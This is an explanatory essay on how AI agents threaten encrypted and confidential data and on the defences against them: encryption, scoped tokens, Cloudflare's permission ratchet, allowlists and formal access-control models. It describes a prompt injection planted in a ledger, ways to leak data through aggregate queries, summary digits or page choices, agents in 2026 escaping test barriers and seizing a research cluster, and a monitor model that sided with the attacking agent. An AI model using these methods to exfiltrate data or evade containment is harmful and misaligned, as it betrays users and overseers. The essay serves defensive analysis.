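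Phones normally keep apps separate, so a game can't open Signal's storage. An agent that works across all of them has to bypass that separation. Whittaker compares the access it needs to *root*, the account with unrestricted control of a computer. In Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026), she calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the application and the operating system. The agent also collects what it reads in its *context window*, the material available to the model while it works. An attacker who hijacks the agent can take everything in that window without breaking any encryption, and Whittaker says "our encryption no longer matters" at that point.

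Spyware on a phone has always been able to read decrypted messages. Now ordinary software from the phone's own maker reads them too, even when the phone's owner has done nothing careless. Her comparison with root access overstates what some agents can do, but this does little to support her opponents, because Muse needed only permissions that users had granted during setup.

Her conclusion goes too far in one respect, because encryption still keeps out the phone network, Signal's staff and anyone tapping the line. An attacker who wants a million people's messages can't get them from Signal's server. But if a million people use an assistant that runs on one company's servers, the attacker may be able to get their messages there, from the kind of central target that end-to-end encryption was supposed to eliminate.

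Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who argued against Whittaker in the debate, replied that an agent lets an average person opt out of every data broker with a six-word prompt. He added that people will learn to improve agents by using them. Opting out this easily is a real gain for privacy, and for some users it may outweigh the loss. But it doesn't answer Whittaker's point about encryption, because the agent in Chilson's example also needs access to its user's information.

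Signal's response shows how little an app can do alone. On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it would block screenshots inside the app on iPhones running iOS 27, which stops Apple's Siri AI from reading chats off the screen. On Android, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), the app tries to detect an assistant reading the screen and then turns on its screenshot block. Users cannot take screenshots of their own chats unless they turn the protection off. An agent can still read stored files, and Signal has no reliable way to block screenshots on Macs.

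Signal therefore wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to provide a documented way for an app to refuse agents access to its screen, files and notifications. Apple and Google already have settings that exclude particular apps from their assistants, but Clubic's *Comment Signal va empêcher les IA de lire vos messages* points out that the user controls these, not the app's developer. Signal is in effect asking for access control on the phone, because encryption doesn't protect messages from software that reads Ben's screen.

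### The people who did not choose to share

A natural reply to Whittaker is that Ben may do what he likes with messages people send him. He could read Ana's message aloud to a colleague or have a secretary answer it, and using an AI assistant seems no different. Knodel and colleagues accept that no technology can stop a friend from passing on what you told them. An app designed to stop Ben would also limit his control over his own phone.

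The reply works fairly well for the messages Ben wrote, but Ana wrote the rest. Green gives the example of a group chat in which one member turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages in readable form. The others haven't agreed to this and may never find out. A friend who repeats a secret usually chooses which one to repeat and whom to tell, whereas an assistant with standing access reads whatever arrives, including messages its owner hasn't opened. The Meta employee's sister is a real example.

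The more people receive an encrypted message, the more likely it is that an agent will read it. Suppose Ana writes to ten people, each of whom has a one in five chance of using an assistant that reads the chat, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that an agent reads her message is about 89%. If only one in twenty people used such an assistant, the chance would still be about 40%. Ana can't lower either probability by turning off the assistants on her own phone.

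Knodel and colleagues recommend that assistants in encrypted apps be off by default and that their makers consider the consent of the whole group, not just the person who turns one on. They also think a provider shouldn't claim without qualification to offer end-to-end encryption if a third party uses the content of any conversation by default. Under these rules, Ana would at least know what to expect. Group consent is harder to arrange, because one reluctant member can block the assistant for everyone unless the majority is allowed to expose that member's messages. A provider can also ask for consent only for assistants it knows about, and it would not have known about Muse.

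A message stays out of agents' reach only if every recipient keeps agents out, and the sender controls none of those decisions. This weakens the claim that unreachable data limits agents, though a hospital or bank can at least make one rule for all its staff and devices.

### Processing on the device

The simplest technical remedy is to run the model on Ben's phone and send nothing to a server. This hides the message from the AI company, its employees and anyone who breaks into its servers. Knodel and colleagues recommend this wherever it is possible. Where it isn't, they say no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and a user's content should be used only to fulfil that user's requests. That rules out training a shared model on it, since other people would use the model too.

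An agent that runs on a phone is limited by the phone's memory, processing power and battery. Green points out that some phones cost $1,400 and have chips designed for AI, while many people use phones that cost a couple of hundred dollars or less. Phones are improving, but so are the models that run only in data centres, so a user who wants the most capable agent will often have to send data off the phone.

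An agent that processes data locally can still read all of it. Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows takes a screenshot every few seconds and puts the text into a searchable database on the user's computer. It can therefore keep the text of messages that Signal was supposed to delete after a set time. In 404 Media's *Signal’s President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*, Whittaker called Recall a "plaintext honeypot", a store of unencrypted text that attracts attackers. A local agent that books a restaurant also has to send the restaurant some information, which may include more of Ben's messages than the booking requires.

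Green worries that governments could also question the agent. The European Union and Britain have debated laws that would require companies to scan private messages for illegal material. Much of that scanning would need AI that understands conversations, which companies have been reluctant to build. Once a capable agent is on the phone for the user's convenience, a government could demand, wherever the model runs, that it answer questions about its owner, such as whether they are cheating on their taxes.

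### Protected hardware on a server

If a phone can't run the model, the company can run it on a server designed to keep its own staff from seeing the data. In Apple's version, Private Cloud Compute, each server starts only approved software and stores nothing long-term, and the system sends each request to a different random server. Before sending a server any data, the phone checks its *attestation*, a signed statement that contains a fingerprint of the server's software. Apple has to list the same fingerprint in a public log, so it can't quietly substitute a version that copies messages.

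The message is still readable inside the machine while the model works on it, but the hardware hides it from everyone outside, including Apple's employees and intruders elsewhere in its network. Green considers this a much weaker guarantee than encryption, because it relies on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right, and because the system still gathers valuable data in one place. He also thinks the system is obviously better than ordinary servers that employees can log in to.

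Researchers have since shown that someone with physical access to comparable machines can get around their protections. Battering RAM, an attack published in autumn 2025, did this on Intel and AMD chips with a circuit board costing about $50, placed between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail, published the same autumn, worked against newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted pattern. The researchers could use repeated patterns to work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestations. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass the check, and users' devices will then send it their data.

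Neither attack works over the internet, and neither was aimed at Apple's machines. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. But the people who run the data centre can most easily open a server, and they are among those this hardware is supposed to exclude. The hardware remains a good defence against remote intruders and curious employees without physical access to the machines. It is a much less certain defence against a determined operator or a government that can compel one.

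According to Help Net Security, Signal has a different objection, that the companies that own the platforms would still decide which privacy guarantees to offer. This would be true even if the hardware were perfect.

### Computing on encrypted data

A more radical remedy is never to decrypt the data on the server. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. A toy version takes only a few sums.

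Let the secret key be 10,007 and let the messages be numbers below 100. To encrypt 12, the user adds a random multiple of the key, say 35 × 10,007 = 350,245, and a small random multiple of 100, say 300. The result is 350,557. To encrypt 30, the user picks 52 × 10,007 = 520,364 and 500, which gives 520,894. The server, which doesn't have the key, adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 871,451. The user divides this by 10,007, gets a remainder of 842, and keeps the last two digits, 42, which is 12 + 30.

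It works because the multiples of the key add up to another multiple of the key, which the division removes. The multiples of 100 are *noise*, which makes the key hard to find from the encrypted numbers (though not in an example this small). Noise grows as the server calculates. Without the key's multiples, the two numbers are 312 and 530, and their sum, 842, is below 10,007. Their product, 165,360, is above 10,007, so if the server multiplied the encrypted numbers instead of adding them, the user would decrypt the wrong answer. Real schemes use much larger numbers and have ways of reducing the noise during long calculations, which makes them slow. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

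*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a small cloud server. An ordinary computer sorts 50 unencrypted numbers in a few millionths of a second, which is tens of millions of times faster. Sorting is an unfavourable case, because comparing encrypted numbers is awkward and the method used compares far more pairs than an ordinary sort would. Adding up a column takes much less computation. Green judged in January 2025 that the best schemes could handle only very small AI models, of the sort that a weak phone could run anyway, and he expected that barrier to last a long time.

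Besides running slowly, a model that worked entirely on encrypted data would produce encrypted decisions, and a restaurant can't accept an encrypted booking. Ben's phone would have to decrypt each decision and carry it out, then encrypt the restaurant's reply and send it back to the model for the next step. Computing on encrypted data therefore suits a fixed calculation, such as a total or a ranking, much better than a task in which the agent has to react to what it finds.

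### Giving an agent the answer without the records

Many tasks need only a fixed calculation. For example, a manager's agent can report the average salary in a department without seeing individual salaries. AgentCrypt, built by Karthikeyan and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, is a set of rules for such cases, where one agent has access to a database and another agent sends questions to the first. The current version has three levels. The lowest is meant for public information and offers no protection.

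At Level 2, every cell in the database has a policy that specifies who may read it. The database agent fetches cells through a tool that encrypts the contents of each one so that only someone with a key for its policy can decrypt them. Suppose an HR agent asks for Aron's salary on behalf of his manager, Alice, and the database agent fetches Aaron's by mistake. Alice can't decrypt the number she receives, because Aaron has a different manager, so the mistake doesn't reveal his salary.

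Level 3 allows calculations. In its standard form, the database agent sees the records, and a separate program called the *wrapper* encrypts whatever the agent sends out. By default, only someone entitled to see every record that went into an answer can decrypt it. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either number, but she could learn whether Charlie earns more than $100,000 from which one she gets. The rule prevents her from decrypting the answer because it depends on Charlie's salary.

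The same rule would also prevent her from learning the department's average. AgentCrypt therefore adds approved tools that compute particular functions, each with its own policy about who may see the result. If even the database agent must not see the records, they can stay under homomorphic encryption, which is slower, as described above.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system in 914 scenarios, including prompt injections modelled on real incidents. The agents answered correctly in about 84% of them, and no private data leaked in any. The absence of leaks mostly reflects the design. The researchers assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, so they leave protection entirely to the wrapper, which doesn't depend on the model. That is a better basis for trust than a model that usually follows its instructions. In one test, the wrapper protected the data even though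 an AI agent assigned to filter out improper requests let through questions about who had the highest or lowest score, which its instructions described as privacy violations.

The guarantee depends on the policies being correct. The system stops if a cell has no policy, as it did in all 120 queries designed to test this, but it can't detect that someone has attached the wrong policy, and enforces it anyway. Someone also has to label every cell in advance, which is feasible for a payroll table but much harder for a mailbox. Once Alice's own agent decrypts an answer for her, that answer is as exposed as the message on Ben's phone.

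### What many answers reveal together

An answer can also reveal more than the author of the policy intended. One AgentCrypt scenario lets a participant in a clinical trial ask for the lowest rate of compliance with the treatment, but not whose it was. That rate is one person's record, and anyone who knows that a friend in the trial kept missing doses can guess whose.

An agent can combine permitted answers to work out something it isn't allowed to see. Suppose a company lets agents ask for the average salary of any group of at least ten people. An agent asks about a team of eleven and gets $61,000, so the team earns $671,000 in total. It then asks about the same team without Dana and gets $60,000, or $600,000 in total for ten people. The difference, $71,000, is Dana's salary. The rule allows both questions, and the same method would still work if the minimum were a hundred people.

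Yes-or-no questions are just as effective. If an agent may ask whether a hidden number is above some threshold, each answer can halve the remaining range, so 20 questions can pick out one number among a million. An agent can easily ask thousands of questions in varied wording, whereas a person might get bored or attract attention.

The standard countermeasure is *differential privacy*, which adds random error to each answer so that including or excluding any one person makes little difference to the answer. The error has to be large enough to hide Dana's $71,000 but small enough to keep the average useful, which is easier in large groups. Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If a system added new random error of about $10,000 to each answer, an agent that asked the same question 100 times and averaged the replies would reduce the error to about $1,000. A system therefore has to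 limit the total number or precision of its answers and refuse further questions after reaching that limit.

Karthikeyan and colleagues call differential privacy the natural complement to their system but say that its use in conversations with language models is unsettled. They cite an attack that succeeded nearly half the time against a system designed to provide differential privacy. A limit on questions must apply jointly to everyone who might pool their answers, since ten agents with separate accounts can otherwise ask ten times as many questions.

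## Credentials and network limits set by whoever runs the agent

The people who hold data decide how to encrypt it and which questions to answer. Whoever runs an agent can also limit what it reaches by choosing which credentials it gets and which servers its machine can contact.

### Why passwords and long-lived keys suit agents badly

Most credentials that programs use are *bearer* credentials, which anyone with a copy can use from any machine. Passwords and application programming interface (API) keys, the long strings that give programs access to online services, both work this way. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how a coding agent inherits whatever credentials are on its developer's computer, such as keys for logging in to servers and tokens for publishing software. Other programs on the computer can often read the same files. In 2025, malicious versions of the programming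 tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, using AI tools installed there to help search for them.

Keys also keep working after an agent has finished its task. In *The Agent Access Model*, which the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock points out that service accounts were meant for software that runs for years, such as a payroll system. An agent may finish in minutes, but its still-valid key may remain in memory or a log file. If a company replaces a key once a year, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for six months on average, compared with five minutes for a token that lasts ten minutes. A short lifetime doesn't help against fast misuse, though, since an agent can read a table and send it elsewhere in seconds.

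Many organisations still use long-lived keys. Ganesan cites a count by the security vendor Astrix, which found that 53% of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the main standard for limited logins. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. When ten agents share a key, the company can't tell from the key which of them deleted a file, and it can't cut off one without cutting off all ten.

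### A login limited to one task

OAuth is behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The user approves certain permissions, and an *authorization server* issues the app a token that carries them, so the user doesn't have to give the app a password. The calendar service checks the token whenever the app makes a request. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer credential, so a stolen copy works until it expires.

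Two extensions of OAuth make a much narrower login possible. Suppose a sales manager, Maria, wants an agent to look up a customer's orders.

1. Maria approves the task, which allows the agent to read the order database for ten minutes.
2. The *harness*, the software that runs the model and carries out its requests, creates a pair of keys. It can show the public key to anyone, but it keeps the private key to itself, and the model never sees it.
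3. The harness sends the authorization server Maria's own login token, a token identifying the agent, and the name of the service and permission it wants.
4. The server checks all this against its policy and issues a new token. The token names Maria as the person represented and the agent as the party acting. It also specifies the order database, permission to read, an expiry time and the harness's public key.
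5. For every request, the harness signs a fresh proof with its private key and attaches it to the token. The database checks that the proof matches the key named in the token, that the token hasn't expired and that it permits the action. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

Swapping a broad token for a narrow one follows *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693. The standard permits both *delegation*, in which the new token names Maria and the agent, and *impersonation*, in which it names only Maria and the database can't tell her from the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. When that happens, nobody can tell from the logs whether Maria or her agent made a change.

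Jones and colleagues leave it to whoever sets up token exchange to decide how to protect the tokens and which parties should trust each other. The exchange also leaves Maria's original, broader token valid, so the narrow token limits nothing if the agent can still get the original. If the harness requests "read" and "write" for both a ledger and a message channel, the request covers all four combinations, including permission to write to the ledger, even if the agent only needs to read the ledger and write to the channel. A token also can't be narrower than the permissions a service defines. If the order database offers only "read orders", something else has to confine the agent to one customer's orders.

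The signed proofs follow *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a 2023 standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (RFC 9449). A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. But each proof covers only the type of request (such as fetching or submitting data) and the main part of the web address. It doesn't cover the contents, so the same proof would fit a payment of $10 or $10,000. Silverlock therefore wants the harness to finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly what it checked. The standard also offers little protection against hostile code that can use the private key, because that code can sign its own proofs. Fett and colleagues explicitly leave this case out of scope.

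South judges that OAuth works well when one organisation controls all the accounts and the user is present. It falls short when an agent crosses between organisations, works long after the user has left, or serves several people with different permissions. Otsuka and colleagues similarly find that OAuth handles one handover of permission well but not a chain of them. A token can list everyone in the chain, but under the 2020 standard a service must ignore all but the current party when it decides on access. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) adds that existing specifications lack a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token.

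Published tests of task-limited logins are scarce. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) built a website where agents make mock purchases and a server that issues each agent a temporary key. A user assigns the agent a trust level, which determines what the agent may read and how long it may work, from five minutes to two hours. To log in, the agent combines the key with a random number from the website, and the site checks the result.

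Kim and Kim ran five trials for each condition and trust level. Every valid login succeeded and every invalid one failed. An agent with low trust could read the user's email address but not the phone number, and the site ended sessions at their time limit. Successful runs took 127 to 140 seconds on average, and the differences between trust levels came from the model's processing time.

Having only five trials hardly matters for fixed checks, which should give the same answer every time. A more serious limitation is that the whole system ran on a single host and nobody attacked it. The experiment shows that the scheme works when everyone uses it as intended, but not how it would handle inputs its designers hadn't thought of.

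### A nightly reconciliation under Cloudflare's model

A narrow token can still permit a leak if the agent needs both confidential data and a way to send messages. The Agent Access Model deals with this by removing permissions while the task runs. In Silverlock's example, an agent checks a company's accounts every night. It fetches a settlement report from the company's payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It may also open a support case with the processor for certain defined exceptions.

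Before the model starts, the system works out which permissions both the approved task and the party that started it allow. The agent gets those permissions for ten minutes. It has no general ability to send messages or contact websites. The settlement report counts as protected data, and the agent loses two of its permissions when the report arrives.

| Action | At the start | Once the report has arrived |
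|---|---|---|
| Fetch the settlement report | Allowed | Refused |
| Open a support case with the processor | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the two ledgers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post a summary in a fixed format to the finance channel | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anything else | Refused | Refused |

Before the harness shows the report to the model, it signals every component that enforces the limits to close the two routes, and waits until all of them have confirmed. If one fails to respond, the model never gets the report. Without this wait, a part of the agent working in parallel could send the data out before the route closed. Silverlock calls the mechanism a Trust Ratchet because permissions can only shrink during a task.

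In the example, someone has planted a prompt injection in a ledger entry, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the harness blocks the request. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network blocks that too. An ordinary least-privilege list would not have stopped this leak, because the agent was legitimately allowed to open support cases.

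The agent can still post its summary, so Silverlock restricts that as well. The summary may contain only a status and numerical totals, with no free text, and it always goes to the same channel. A manipulated agent could still hide information in the totals. For example, if the summary had ten totals of nine digits each, the agent could fit five 16-digit card numbers into the 90 digits. Only the finance team would receive them, so an outsider would also need access to that channel.

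This protection makes the agent less useful. The agent presumably discovers most exceptions by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer open a support case about them. Somebody has to authorize a new task, which starts with the same restrictions unless an authorized step first clears the data for release. That seems acceptable for a nightly job with few exceptions, but it would be a serious drawback for an agent that mainly resolves exceptions.

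The model also depends on somebody deciding in advance what each kind of task needs. Silverlock suggests using logs to improve these decisions. A permission that goes unused through many successful runs may be unnecessary, or it may be there for a rare emergency. Repeated refusals may mean the task needs more access, or that an attacker keeps trying. A person therefore reviews each proposed change, and changes apply only to later tasks.

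Cloudflare sells the kind of network and access-control products this model calls for, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The model is a reference design with no test results. Its reasoning is sound where all of the agent's actions pass through the harness or the network filter, but Silverlock acknowledges that the model can't prevent leaks by any other path or through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

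### Permissions on parts of a page

Many agents use websites the way people do, by looking at the screen and clicking. South warns that these agents bypass the authorization controls built for APIs. If the user is already logged in, the agent sees the whole page and can press any button on it.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that uses the same permissions to restrict an agent's access to APIs and web pages. Each application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, has years that contain months, which contain days. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent calls an API, AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted every permission it needs. A request to read June and July fails if the user has granted only June. On a web page, AC4A covers the forbidden parts with dark boxes before the agent sees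 the page.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a tic-tac-toe game and then on a flight booking that involved Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June, the agent could find free dates in that month but could not open July or add an event. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user approved that flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The researchers also tested requests that the system should block, and it blocked them. They do not report success rates over many tasks or any attempts by an attacker to get around the system.

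AC4A's main practical weakness is the file that maps parts of a page to the information they show. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a page redesign can make such a file outdated. Parts of a page that the file doesn't mention stay visible, so if Outlook changed the label that AC4A uses to find the calendar, the agent might see the whole calendar. Cloudflare's model blocks anything its policy doesn't name, which is safer but would make most web pages unusable until someone had described them in full.

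AC4A's permissions also last until the user removes them. An agent given permission to change one event on a given day could later use that permission to delete another event on the same day. The current version also cannot directly express a rule such as "spend less than $200", which is probably one of the first rules a shopper would want.

### Keys kept in hardware

The standard for signed proofs stops protecting a token once an attacker can copy the private key. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would prevent copying by adapting *passkeys*, which people use to log in to websites. A phone or laptop typically stores a passkey in protected hardware that can sign with the key without revealing it. The browser supplies the website's address, so a fake bank site can't obtain a login that works at the real one. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey on its own, because a person has to confirm every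 use.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator uses protected hardware to store a different key for each agent and service. The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so text that fools the model can't make it log in to an impostor. With their own passkey, the user signs a *mandate* that lists the allowed services and actions and when permission ends. The agent can then take routine actions on its own. For riskier ones, such as publishing software, the authenticator sends a description to the user's phone for approval, which covers only that action.

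Hardware stops an attacker from copying the key but not necessarily from using it. A malicious program on the same laptop could send the authenticator a signing request. Ganesan proposes that the authenticator sign only for programs it started itself, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. A manipulated agent could still misuse any service its mandate allows.

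Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. These are one designer's judgements about a system that is not yet fully built, and there are no measurements of its security, speed or ease of use. The case for hardware keys is strongest for incidents like the Nx theft, because the malicious software would find no reusable credentials in files.

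Requiring human approval also risks *approval fatigue*. South expects users to face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex. Silverlock recalls that Windows once asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped reading the prompts. At ten seconds each, a thousand approvals would take nearly three hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Ganesan and Silverlock therefore reserve approval for important actions, but Ganesan leaves it to future studies to test whether people judge even those carefully.

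### Outbound allowlists

Credentials limit what an agent can do at services that check them. They don't stop it from sending data to a server that requires no credential, such as one that hosts a public web form or one that an attacker runs. To prevent this, the operator needs an outbound allowlist. The filter that enforces the list has to cover any programs the agent starts, or the agent could use one of them to connect to a blocked server.

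Some operators instead write in the agent's instructions that it must never send data to outsiders. Silverlock says this influences the agent's behaviour but enforces nothing. The model reads both the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as text, and may follow the wrong one. It may also make a mistake without outside interference. A network filter doesn't interpret the text, so persuasive wording can't get it to allow a forbidden destination. That also means it can't make an exception when the agent has a good reason to go there.

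An allowlist limits an agent only as much as the services on it do. A coding agent may need a code-hosting site to download software, but the site also accepts uploads from anyone with an account. If the agent's connection to the site is encrypted, the filter can usually see which site the agent has contacted but not whether it is downloading a library or uploading the company's files to a stranger's account. To tell the difference, the operator has to decrypt the traffic at a checkpoint or control the request in the harness. Silverlock recommends limits in both the harness and the network, so that a mistake in one doesn't leave the agent unrestricted.

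Even harmless-looking requests can carry information. If an agent can choose between 16 permitted pages, each choice conveys four bits to anyone who can see which page it visits, so 32 visits are enough to reveal a 128-bit key. Shortening the list reduces how fast data can leak, but the agent can still leak data through any choice an outsider can observe.

### Isolation and usefulness

In 2026, agents at OpenAI got past the barriers around their training and test systems, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Agents at Anthropic and Google also reached outside systems, but they had no barrier to get past because, as Green notes, a vendor's test environment had given them a direct internet connection.

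A missing barrier is evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show what capable agents can defeat. The OpenAI case is better evidence of agents' abilities, though it also illustrates Green's complaint about bad containment. By his account, one of the company's teams saw a warning sign in late May, and nobody acted until early July. He concludes that OpenAI effectively had no security team with clear authority over training and testing. A well-run company could at least have stopped the agents sooner.

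Even with better management, agents would still need outside information, and their access to it is especially hard to limit in training and testing. Developers want realistic tests, and an agent with no outside connection can easily tell that it is being tested. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes thousands of researchers constantly adding tools and changing the environments in which models train. Each change can undermine an assumption that the security depended on.

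The operator still has to check the traffic on every permitted route. Suppose a company's agents make a million permitted requests a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones would flag about ten harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones. People could perhaps review a thousand flagged requests a day, but they can't read a million, so another AI model has to do the first sorting.

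Green thinks this brings back the problem isolation was supposed to avoid, because developers who can't trust the agent have to trust a model that guards it, and that model will often be cheaper and less capable. He cites a warning from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. When its analysts used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the Hugging Face attack, the model often accepted the attacking agent's point of view uncritically. This is only one observation about one model, but it shows that a guard can fail without being hacked.

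Green's argument is strongest for agents with broad access. When an agent may write free text to many recipients, a guard has to understand what the text means and why the agent is sending it. But ordinary software can check that a reconciliation agent has posted a status and ten totals to the right channel, and that check gets no harder as the agent gets smarter.

Meta's Muse already combines the two approaches. According to Green, it runs in a container that keeps credentials away from the model, while components outside the container decide whether to allow the model's actions. He admires the design but doubts that those components will always recognise a harmful request. He compares the task to the long struggle against spam and computer viruses.

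An operator can therefore limit an agent most tightly when the work is predictable. The nightly reconciliation needs only four operations, which somebody can list in advance. If a manager asks an agent to find out why sales have fallen, nobody knows beforehand which records, websites or colleagues it will need. The operator can then either grant broad access at the start or make the agent stop and ask each time it needs something new.

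## How separate permissions combine into wider access

An operator can have a good reason for giving an agent each account and still lose track of what the accounts together let it reach. One account often gives access to another. A mailbox receives login codes, a shared folder may hold colleagues' password lists, and a program's settings file may contain the key to its database. The agent's reach therefore depends on both which resources the operator grants and what is stored in them.

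### Calculating an agent's reach

Let *G* be the set of resources that the operator grants. For each resource *r*, let need(*r*) be the credentials required to open it, and let yield(*r*) be the credentials that an agent inside it can find or obtain. The calculation runs in rounds:

- *R*₀ = *G*
- *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ plus every resource *r* whose need(*r*) is contained in the combined yield of the resources in *R*ₙ

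The calculation stops when a round adds no new resources, and the set then contains everything the agent can reach. Every earlier round adds at least one resource, so the calculation always stops if the list of resources is finite. A resource with several ways in, such as a password or a reset link, joins the set as soon as the agent can use one of them.

Suppose an operator grants an agent a mailbox and nothing else.

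| Resource | What opens it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The operator's grant | Password-reset links for the file store |
| File store | A reset link | The database key |
| Database | The database key | Nothing further |

*R*₀ contains only the mailbox. The mailbox contains a password reset link for the file store, so *R*₁ adds the file store. The file store holds the database key, so *R*₂ adds the database. The next round adds nothing, so the agent reaches three resources although the operator granted only one. If the company sent password resets to an address the agent can't read, the agent would reach only the mailbox. If the company instead moved the database key out of the file store, the agent would still reach the mailbox and the file store.

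An assessment of what an agent can reach through a mailbox must include credentials that haven't arrived yet. Even if an operator searches the mailbox and finds no password reset link, the agent can request one from the file store's login page and wait for the email. A second login step would keep the agent out of the file store only if the code went somewhere the agent can't read, such as the owner's phone, rather than to the same mailbox.

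Two permissions together can also give an agent access to a system that neither would alone. Suppose the payroll system requires a password, which is in an old email, and a one-time code, which arrives in a chat account. An agent with access to only the mailbox or only the chat account can't open payroll, but an agent with access to both can. If one administrator approves the mailbox and another approves the chat account, each can review their own decision and find nothing wrong.

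Separate limits on quantity can also add up to more than the user authorized. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents that may each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A single agent can also buy twice if it repeats a purchase that seemed to have timed out. The remedy is for agents to reserve each purchase in a shared record before making it. Checking the limit and reserving the purchase must happen in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last permitted item.

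Military and government networks had a version of this problem long before AI agents. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) is about connected computers that have each passed a security review for the data they handle. For example, a computer approved for top secret and secret material may be connected to another approved for secret and confidential material. An attacker who defeats both can move top secret data down to the confidential level, and neither computer was judged strong enough to separate those two levels.

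### Why no general test exists

The calculation above assumes that the list of resources is fixed and that credentials only accumulate. In real systems, users also create accounts, pass permissions on and withdraw them. These changes make it much harder to determine whether a permission can ever reach the wrong party.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an access control system as a table. Each row stands for a user or running program, each column stands for something it might use, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that item. Commands change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of steps, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a user or file. A typical command is "If Sam owns the file, let Joe read it."

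A right *leaks* when a command puts it into a cell of the access table that didn't already contain it. Ordinary sharing therefore counts as a leak, so it is more useful to ask whether a right can still leak after everyone trusted with it has been removed from the table. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system.

Their proof uses a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, by following a finite set of rules. It was already known that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a designated final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to make an access table imitate any Turing machine:

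1. Each cell of the tape becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One extra right marks where the machine is on the tape and what state it is in.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command, which checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user.

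The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the Turing machine enters that state. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

On a real computer, the number of users and files is limited, so a program could in principle examine every possible table, but there are usually too many to check in practice. A table with ten rows, twenty columns and three kinds of right has 600 yes-or-no entries and therefore 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10¹⁸⁰. Harrison and colleagues also showed that even without commands that create anything, the problem belongs to a class that probably requires exponential time.

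The result still allows proofs that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues say it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because they have to work on restricted or individual cases anyway. Their paper also gives a procedure for deciding safety in systems where every command performs a single step, though they considered those systems too simple to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li later found, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, that the analysis of these simple systems had wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored. The impossibility proof doesn't rely on that assumption.

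Designers need to keep the rules for passing on permissions simple enough to analyse. If every tool on an agent platform can have its own rules for sharing access, designers may have no way to check what access a new tool makes possible.

### A model that can be checked

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the take-grant model as a response to the 1976 result. The model represents programs and files as points, joined by arrows that show the rights one has over another. Besides ordinary rights such as reading, a program can have the *take* right over another, which lets it copy any right the other holds. It can also have the *grant* right, which lets it give the other any right of its own. Beyond using these rights, programs can only create new points and give up rights they have.

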